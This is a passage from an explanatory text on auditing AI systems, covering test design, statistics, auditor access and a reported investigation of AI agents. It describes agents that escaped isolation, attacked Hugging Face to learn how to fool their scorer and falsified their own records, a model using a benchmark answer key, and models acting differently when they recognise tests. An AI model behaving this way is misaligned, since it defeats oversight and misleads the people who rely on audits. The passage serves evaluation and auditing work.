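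Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about governance go out of date more slowly than findings about a model's behaviour, because decision-making structures change less often than models and the methods used to attack them. They give no measurements to support this, and a reorganisation could make a governance finding out of date in a week, but they are probably right most of the time. In December 2025, they also saw little evidence that outside checks on the developers of the most capable models covered company-wide governance.

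### Where records mislead

A document can accurately describe a system that has since changed. The FRC gives the example of an auditor who provides an AI tool with last year's memo about a company. Some of the memo is out of date, so the tool's output misses important considerations. Outdated documents mislead human readers too. The employer's policy might date from a version of the résumé tool that showed recruiters the whole résumé before any summary. The auditor should check that the document describes the version of the software used during the period under audit.

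Selected results can mislead even when each is genuine. If a biased tool has a 36% chance of passing a 20-pair test, as in the earlier example, a supplier that runs the test five times, with fresh pairs each time, has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. Repeating the published test would give another clean result more than a third of the time, so an auditor would need to see the other four runs to detect the selection.

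Documents written for the auditor are harder to assess than records produced by the work itself, such as a mail server's log, which takes some effort to fake. Minutes, sign-off sheets and risk registers often exist mainly because an auditor will ask for them, so staff may be tempted to write them just before the audit.

Allegations against Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security and privacy audits, suggest how this could happen on a large scale. They mostly concern SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, rather than AI audits. In March, an anonymous writer claiming to be a customer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the start-up gave its customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that it drafted the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had independently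 reviewed the evidence.

Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, which states that the company issues no audit reports, that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that its minutes and policies are templates for customers to revise. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign. He also apologised to customers and conceded that Delve had fallen short of its own standard. He promised free repeat audits and said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that interacts with audit workflows.

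Y Combinator, which had invested in the start-up Delve, parted ways with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Inc. reported that several customers were moving to rivals. Both reports, and The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), attribute the central allegations to the anonymous posts, so the allegations are best treated as unproven.

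Delve's defence of its templates is partly convincing. Companies that follow the same standard will describe their controls in similar words, so similar policies prove little. But minutes and incident reports describe events, and two companies should not have identical ones. DeepDelver claims that customers could complete a security exercise by accepting three ready-made "incidents". An auditor who found the same three at several companies would have much stronger evidence than matching policies provide. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a lawyers' note for buyers of such reports, also advises them to be curious when dozens of organisations all report no incidents.

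DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. If this is true, an auditor who only confirmed that the policies existed would have passed the company, even if Delve had meant them purely as a starting point. Checking whether a record describes something real can be quick. For a set of board minutes, the auditor can ask for the calendar invitation and the papers sent out beforehand, then separately ask two of the people listed as present what the board decided.

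## Testing how the system behaves

To check claims (a) to (c), the auditor has to run the résumé tool, using much the same procedure for each claim. The auditor draws test cases from the applications the employer receives, adds difficult and hostile ones, runs the installed version several times on each case, and grades the outputs. The result should be a failure rate and the range of rates plausible given the evidence, because the rate alone can be badly misleading.

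### Choosing the test cases

The employer's own files are the best source of ordinary cases. To test claim (b), on invented qualifications, the auditor can list every application from the past year and pick from the list at random. Other ways of choosing tend to make the tool look better than it is, because a supplier's demonstration files are usually clean and well formatted, and last week's applications may all be for the same warehouse job. The list should include files the tool could not process properly, since those are likely to have produced the worst summaries.

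A random sample will contain few difficult cases, so the auditor adds more and counts them separately. Suppose 2% of applicants send a scanned résumé. The auditor tests 600 ordinary files and 200 scans, and finds invented qualifications in 3 of the ordinary summaries (0.5%) and 20 of the scanned ones (10%). Pooling the two groups gives 23 failures in 800, or 2.9%, which is too high because scans make up 25% of the test but only 2% of applications. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.7%. The employer needs both this overall estimate and the separate figure for scans, because one applicant in ten who sends a scan gets a summary with an invented qualification. Good results on scans would not have shown how the tool handles other formats, such as two-column layouts. As Owotogbe and colleagues point out, evidence of robustness under one kind of change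 does not establish it under another.

Public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test questions, are cheaper but are not drawn from the queries the audited system receives. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks might resemble what real attackers type, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public record of attacks to check them against.

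NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US standards agency issued in February 2026, separates a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second figure has a larger margin of error, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. In NIST's analysis, some pairs of language models differ clearly on the fixed set, but the evidence does not show a difference in the wider population. An employer using a system to assess job applicants needs to know how well it will work on next year's applicants, so the larger margin is the right one to use.

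### Running the installed version more than once

The auditor should submit test files through the employer's upload page, as applicants do, with version 4.2 and the employer's cut-off in place. A demonstration copy may differ from the live system in ways nobody notices, such as using a different text extractor.

Language models can also give different outputs for the same input. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study in which researchers ran each task five times on 14 leading models. AI agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another under identical conditions. A single run cannot show whether an agent always fails on the same 30% of tasks, a fault that someone can trace and work around, or fails on a different 30% each time. NIST gives a similar example. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about simple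 tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid, but they were more consistent between attempts on the table problems.

The Princeton researchers also recommend rewording inputs without changing their meaning. The agents in their study often coped with technical faults, such as a service that timed out, yet failed when someone phrased an instruction differently. For the résumé tool, this might mean writing "RN" for "registered nurse", or moving the education section above the work history. The researchers call their findings preliminary. The problem may also be milder for the résumé tool, because an agent carrying out a long task has more chances to go wrong than a tool that writes one summary.

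An auditor who runs each résumé several times has to decide in advance what counts as one failure. Each applicant normally gets one summary, so the share of runs that fail is the figure that matches claim (b). The share of résumés that fail at least once in five runs will be higher. Kaur uses the published safety results for Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to show how easily a report can mix up the two measures. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but reported only that four prompts had led to a harmful response. Readers can use that count to estimate the failure rate per prompt, with a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, although responses are what users receive.

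### How many tests are enough

If the auditor grades 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no invented qualifications, the true rate could still be above zero. A tool that invents qualifications in 0.5% of summaries would produce a clean set of 300 more than a fifth of the time. The usual upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 300 clean tests, the 95% upper bound is about 1%.

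Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. A claim of "below 0.1%" takes 2,995, and "below 0.01%" takes 29,956. At five minutes a summary, one reader would need about 25 hours to check 299 summaries and 250 hours to check 2,995, and the criterion for claim (b) calls for two readers. Claims about very rare failures therefore quickly become impractical to test this way. Kaur calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would have a 73% chance of passing StrongREJECT, a public benchmark with 313 prompts, without a single failure.

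A few failures widen the range considerably. Three failures in 300 tests is an observed rate of 1%, but the 95% range runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. The true rate might be a fifth of the supplier's threshold or almost three times it. The auditor should report the count, the rate and the range, and conclude that the test does not support the claim, not that the claim is false. The employer may reasonably ask for more tests before rejecting the tool.

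An auditor who requires zero failures will also reject many good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. A larger test can allow some failures and still keep the chance of passing a tool at the 1% threshold to one in twenty. The auditor can accept one failure in 473 tests, or three in 773. The tool with the 0.5% rate would pass the 773-test version about 46% of the time. A supplier that is confident in its tool therefore has a reason to pay for more tests.

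The auditor must set the number of tests and the permitted failures before starting. Suppose the auditor plans 299 tests, finds one failure, and extends the test to 473 in the hope of finding no more. The tool then gets two chances to pass, and the risk of passing a bad tool rises above 5%. Legitimate methods of testing in stages use stricter limits at each stage to make up for the extra chances.

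Comparing two versions of a system takes more tests than checking one version against a threshold. Kaur estimates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A few hundred tests are probably too few to support a supplier's claim that it has halved its error rate.

### Near-duplicate tests

All these figures assume independent tests. Suppose somebody makes 300 test résumés by taking 30 real ones and creating ten versions of each, with a different town and telephone number. If the tool summarises one version correctly, it will probably summarise the other nine correctly too, so the 300 results contain much less information than results from 300 separate résumés would.

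A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions in each family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. It is 0 when the versions behave like unrelated résumés and 1 when they always succeed or fail together. For 300 clean tests in families of ten, the correction gives:

| Similarity within families (ρ) | Effective number of tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
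|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Kaur, who applies this correction to AI benchmarks, warns that it is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence where it matters. If every output passed, the results can't show whether failures cluster, so the auditor has to estimate ρ from an earlier test that did have failures or assume a high value. It is easier to use 300 different résumés. Repeated runs are also dependent, because five summaries of one résumé are closely related. They are useful for measuring consistency but add little to the sample.

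### Correcting for mistakes in grading

Because reading outputs is slow, auditors may use another language model to grade them. Automated graders miss some real errors and wrongly flag some good outputs. When real errors are rare, the wrongly flagged outputs can outnumber them.

Suppose the grader catches 90% of real errors and passes 98% of good summaries, and it flags 3% of all summaries. The tool seems to miss its 1% threshold by a wide margin. But the grader would flag about 2% of summaries even if the tool never made a mistake. The correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests, is:

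true rate = (share flagged + share of good outputs passed − 1) ÷ (share of errors caught + share of good outputs passed − 1)

This gives (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01 ÷ 0.88, which is about 1.1%. In 10,000 summaries, there would be about 114 real errors. The grader would catch 102 of them and raise 198 false alarms, for a total of 300 flags.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their analysis shows that, for a grader with these error rates, the uncorrected failure rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above that. They estimate the grader's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human judgements on a calibration set, then widen the final range to allow for the limited size of that set.

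That allowance can be very large when failures are rare. If people check 200 good summaries and find that the grader passed 196, its pass rate is 98%, but the 95% range runs from about 95% to 99.5%. Across that range, the corrected failure rate goes from zero to about 2.7%, which is too wide to test a 1% threshold. For claim (b), it is better for people to read every summary the grader flags. In the example, they would read 300 summaries instead of 10,000 and confirm the 102 real errors. Only the catch rate would then be uncertain. If it is between 80% and 95%, the true failure rate is between about 1.1% and 1.3%, before allowing for chance in the sample. The auditor can estimate the catch rate by inserting invented qualifications into some summaries, though these may be easier to spot than natural errors.

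Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a new set of outputs if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an output is right or wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when they also depend on which model wrote the output. The denominator of the formula above measures how well a grader tells right outputs from wrong ones. It is 0.88 for the grader in the example and 0 for one whose verdicts are no better than chance. On biology questions, this value was 0.09 for one grader on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. In one comparison, applying a single calibration to both models made the better one look worse, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the auditor should therefore calibrate the grader again before comparing results from before and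 after the change.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

If claim (a) covers the results for real applicants, the auditor compares selection rates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the tool selected 300 of the men and 246 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 24.6%. Dividing the lower by the higher gives the impact ratio, 0.82.

The usual benchmark is 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The tool passes this rule of thumb, but the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.71 to 0.95, so the auditor cannot say that the underlying ratio is above 0.8. The range also excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the auditor reported only that the tool meets the four-fifths rule, readers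 would learn neither fact.

The range depends heavily on the number of applicants. If the tool had selected 30 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, the ratio would be 0.83 but the range would run from about 0.53 to 1.31, which is compatible with serious disadvantage for either sex. An employer that calculates ratios separately for each job family, as it should, will often have this few applicants. To show with 95% confidence that the true ratio is above 0.8 when the observed ratio is 0.82, it would need about 24,000 applicants of each sex. The ratio also doesn't show how large the gap is. Rates of 95% for men and 78% for women also give 0.82, but the women would be 17 percentage points behind rather than 5.

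In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sent the White House a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. Employers can still face claims over practices that look neutral but fall harder on one group, because that liability comes from the Civil Rights Act itself. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) adds that a pronounced gap an employer cannot explain can serve as circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination. The ratio is still worth calculating, but an auditor should treat 0.8 as a convention and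 report the range beside it.

### Changing only the name

An impact ratio does not show why the rates differ. The matched pairs set out for claim (a) differ only in the applicant's name, so nothing else in the applications can explain a difference in results within a pair. Each pair has four possible results: the tool forwards both copies, neither, only the man's or only the woman's. Pairs with the same result for both copies don't show which sex the tool favours, so the finding depends on the other two groups.

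Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 pairs for care jobs, and the tool forwards only the man's copy in 15 and only the woman's in 10. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% range from about 0.5 points in the women's favour to 1.5 in the men's. This range is within the 2-point limit set for claim (a), so the tool passes for that job family. With 200 pairs and results of 3 and 2, the difference is again 0.5 points, but the range extends to 2.7 points in the men's favour, so the auditor could not support the claim even though the tool behaved in the same way.

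Some of these mismatches may have nothing to do with names, because the tool can give different recommendations for the same file. The auditor can measure this by submitting a sample of résumés twice with the name unchanged. If 2% of identical copies get different results, the tool's inconsistency alone would produce about 20 mismatches in 1,000 name pairs, which is close to the 25 observed. Names also suggest age, ethnicity and social class, so a difference between "James" and "Emily" may not be due to sex alone. The auditor should therefore use many names for each sex and match them on these other characteristics as far as possible.

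If the tool passes the paired test but still has an impact ratio of 0.82, the auditor can look for the cause by editing one other feature at a time, for instance by adding the same two-year career break to half the copies. If the break lowers an applicant's chance of going forward, the employer has to decide whether a career break is relevant to the job, which cannot be determined statistically.

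### Searching for the worst case

The tests so far estimate how often the tool fails in ordinary use. An auditor may also want to know how badly someone could make it fail deliberately. For claim (c), the auditor can run a fixed set of hidden texts and count how many change the recommendation, but that rate depends on which texts are in the set. An applicant who wants to beat the tool will try different wordings until one works, and may then post it online. A trick that took 5,000 attempts to discover can succeed every time afterwards, so a success rate of 1 in 5,000 would understate the risk.

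Searching for such a trick is known as red-teaming. A tester tries an attack, studies the response and adjusts the next attempt. A working attack proves that the tool is vulnerable, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the tester may have been unskilled, rushed or unlucky. The rule of three does not help here either. Kaur points out that a hundred attempts by one tester, each building on the last, are one trial rather than a hundred. A second trial would have to start again with a different tester who knows nothing of the first one's work.

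How much an auditor learns from a failed search depends on how often the same search would succeed against seriously vulnerable systems and against acceptable ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for an auditor who initially thinks the two equally likely. If the search succeeds against 90% of seriously vulnerable systems and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing cuts the probability of serious vulnerability from 50% to 10%. If it succeeds against 90% of seriously vulnerable systems and 85% of acceptable ones, finding nothing cuts the probability only to 40%. A determined tester can also succeed against acceptable systems, for instance by finding flaws too minor to matter.

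The auditor rarely knows either figure. Kaur recommends measuring the first by running the search on a system known to have the weakness. For the résumé tool, the supplier could provide a copy with its hidden-text filter switched off. If the testers cannot fool that copy, their failure to fool the real one is very little evidence that it lacks the weakness. Kaur says that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them.

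The report should keep the two kinds of result separate. For the ordinary rate, it should give the employer the count, the sample size and the range. For the search, it should state what the testers could see and do, how long they had, what they tried, whether they passed the check on a weakened copy, and the worst failure they found. Without those details, the employer could mistake "no successful attacks in 10,000 attempts" for a failure rate, when it might only mean that one tester ran an automated script for an afternoon.

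### Whether test results predict use

Researchers have been fairly pessimistic about how well tests predict an AI system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world, and concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real behaviour. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as testers move from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems acting together, because each step adds sources of variation. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce nevertheless considered evaluations among the industry's best evidence about safety.

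Some of the gap comes from details of the test that look unimportant. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and that the format can reverse the ranking of models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the phrasing of a user's message substantially changed how a model behaved. Contrived scenarios are another source of error, separate from the problem of systems that recognise a test and act differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the model's developer, treats it as a sign that a scenario may be unrealistic if the model often says it is in a test.

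*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how well testing before release predicts a model's behaviour afterwards. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed the existing model's last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. They graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about which tools the model had used. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

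The method correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of misbehaviour would rise or fall 84% of the time, counting only types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. One of OpenAI's usual tests, which consists of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, covers only the types that involve forbidden content. On those, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. The forecast rates were generally within two to five times the real ones. The worst forecast was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 in every 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

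These results come from a company studying its own models with its own graders. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better on the types that changed most. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked. The team estimates that without those differences, its worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. These errors are a strong reason for the résumé tool's auditor to test the installed version through the employer's own systems.

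Outside auditors usually can't see a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Williams and colleagues also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

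An employer auditing a résumé tool is in a better position than this in some respects. It holds the real applications, and the tool does one narrow job, so the test can come much closer to actual use. Even so, an estimate of 0.9% is not comfortably below a 1% threshold, because even a good forecast could be off by more than 0.1 percentage points. The employer can also check the forecast cheaply. Three months after installation, the auditor draws 300 new applications at random and has the same readers grade the summaries by the same rules. If the original test suggested a failure rate of 0.5% and the new sample contains 9 failures, the new rate is 3%, with a range of about 1.4% to 5.6%. Either the tool or the applications have changed, or the original test missed something.

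## Access, time and systems that act differently under audit

The résumé tool's auditor has the employer's own files and installation, but most auditors depend on the supplier for access. What the supplier chooses to provide determines which questions they can answer, and the supplier could show them a different system from the one its customers use.

### What an auditor may be given

Debates about access mostly concern the model. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. An auditor with intermediate access may also see scores, such as the tool's rating of each applicant or the probability a language model assigned to each word. White-box access adds the model's internals, chiefly its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes for each input). Staff, records, computing power and time also matter.

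| What the auditor gets | A question it helps to answer | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often does the tool invent a qualification? | Why it does so |
| Scores | How close to the cut-off was each rejected applicant? | What produced the score |
| Internals | Does the model pick up an applicant's sex from a résumé with no name on it? | Whether that affects the recommendation |
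| Training data | Did the model learn from past hiring decisions that favoured men? | How much of the bias it absorbed |
| Staff | Which tests did the supplier run and then drop? | Anything the staff don't know or won't say |
| Logs | What did the tool do with last month's real applicants? | Whatever the logs leave out |
| Computing budget | Does the failure rate hold over 30,000 cases as well as 300? | Cases unlike the ones in the test |
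| Days on site | What explains the gap in the first batch of records? | Whatever turns up after the auditor leaves |

Access to a tool's scores can sometimes make up for limited access to run tests. Suppose a hiring tool rejects any résumé that scores below 50, and it gives the same résumé 48 when the applicant is a man and 31 when the applicant is a woman. An auditor who sees only recommendations records two rejections and learns nothing about which sex the tool favours. An auditor who sees the scores finds a 17-point gap, which would change the outcome if the employer lowered the cut-off to 40. The second auditor needs fewer pairs of résumés because almost every pair provides some information.

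### Three simulated audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure these trade-offs in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, as a proxy for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

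| Audit | Systems audited | Queries | Size of probe (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Spotting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers were simple models that gave yes-or-no answers based on five numbers, one of which marked group membership. In the fairness audit, the probe had to estimate the difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

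A fairness gap is a difference in a system's outputs, so auditors can estimate it by querying the system. More queries make the estimate more precise, just as more applicants narrow the range around an impact ratio.

In the manipulation audit, a simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to give the opposite verdict with similar confidence. The probe had to pick out these false answers. Goyal and colleagues scored it by the chance that it would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. Giving it the raw score as well added 0.08 on average across those budgets. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer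 nearest the input 0.05, for a total of about 0.69, which is still far from reliable. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought no further improvement.

The lie-detection audit used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if researchers had instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data did not fully make up for missing access. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to internals.

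That last figure would be a poor guide to a real audit. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. On one of the other kinds, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made the probes do worse on other kinds, probably because they learned details specific to the kind they had trained on.

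The other limits mostly follow from the design. Goyal and colleagues could train their probes because they already knew the right answers for hundreds of models, which a real auditor does not. Their trade-off charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they would in a typical run, although another audit method might do better with the same resources. A classifier with five inputs is much simpler than a system that reads résumés. The experiments did not test access to weights, training data, logs or staff, but in an auditing game the paper cites, a team with weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with ordinary access missed.

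The paper concludes that access, data and computing can partly replace one another, so an auditor who is refused access might bargain for more queries. That seems reasonable for fairness, but the fairness result holds only if the answers come from the model under audit. In the manipulation audit, the probe could not determine this from the yes-or-no answers.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms they worked under, which others have since quoted in shorter form.

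The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the planned two days. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They agreed to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked them to add. They could not query the internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents, though OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except in the places it marks. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

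The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another discovered a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that would score them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

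An audit that ended after the planned two days would have missed that agents had falsified parts of their own records. On the first visit, the investigators received the full message board late on the final day. On the second, they tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, and found that most of the activity was missing from their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much fuller set, about 1,300 transcripts in all. On the third visit, the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set, and then discovered the falsification. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one action that differed from what the record showed. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

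The investigators ran twelve automated searches of the transcripts but did not have time to read much of the output from three of them. They also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR reports that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

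In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it audits is likely to miss the same faults. In their analysis, if the misses of such auditors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is equivalent to at most two independent auditors. That correlation is assumed and was not measured for this case, but the analysis suggests that running more copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would have helped less than adding a second model from another company.

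Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it. An agent's own account of what it did scores 0. Logs that the provider controls score 1, because the provider can change them but the agent cannot. Logs secured by an outside witness score 2, because any later change would be detected. Records from hardware that certifies which software ran score 3, because even the operator cannot fake them. OpenAI's transcripts would score 1 at best. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the message board's server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, though METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages significantly.

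The agreed scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes would help, and whether the incident was part of a pattern. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that US crash investigators have. METR was more positive and called OpenAI's staff forthcoming. It also disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry into causes could take weeks or months, and thinks narrower ones can get basic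 facts out sooner.

### When the auditor sees a different system

Any behavioural audit assumes that the system under test is the one people use. A dishonest supplier can make that assumption false, as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests. The assumption can also fail by accident, as when a demonstration copy uses a different text extractor from the live system. The auditor's results would then be accurate for the system tested but would not describe the one people use.

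More tests do not help with this, because even 3,000 clean results would come from the wrong version. Full access may not help either. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that an auditor can receive a model's internals and still have no proof that they belong to the system in use.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because something in the input marks it as a test. Saying that the model "recognises" the test need not imply anything like awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* treats the test setting as another input that can change the output.

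Many leading models can now tell tests from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine of them to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The same paper reports a similar experiment with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because they asked the question directly. They also assumed that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

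Models also seem to recognise tests when nobody has asked them whether they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work in which Anthropic found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the study. Models mention it less often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's tests. An auditor who searches a model's written reasoning for phrases such as "this looks like a test" will therefore miss many cases.

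It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and inserting such reasoning reduced it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link unprompted remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download, where adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) mentions a 2025 study that compared how readily 25 models complied with requests when they appeared to be under observation and when they did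 not. Only five showed a gap above 1%.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, fall in between. Damping the model's internal signals of recognising a test led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also ask this with real users. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for an auditor.

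Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in an audit than in real use if the simulation suggests that its actions have no consequences. A model that recognises a test of ability may also score too high. During a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

The risk that the résumé tool will act differently under audit is probably modest. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* reports that models are more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability, and summarising a résumé looks like ordinary work. Claim (a) needs more care, because two identical résumés under the names "James" and "Emily", submitted one after the other, look a lot like a bias test.

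### What auditors can do

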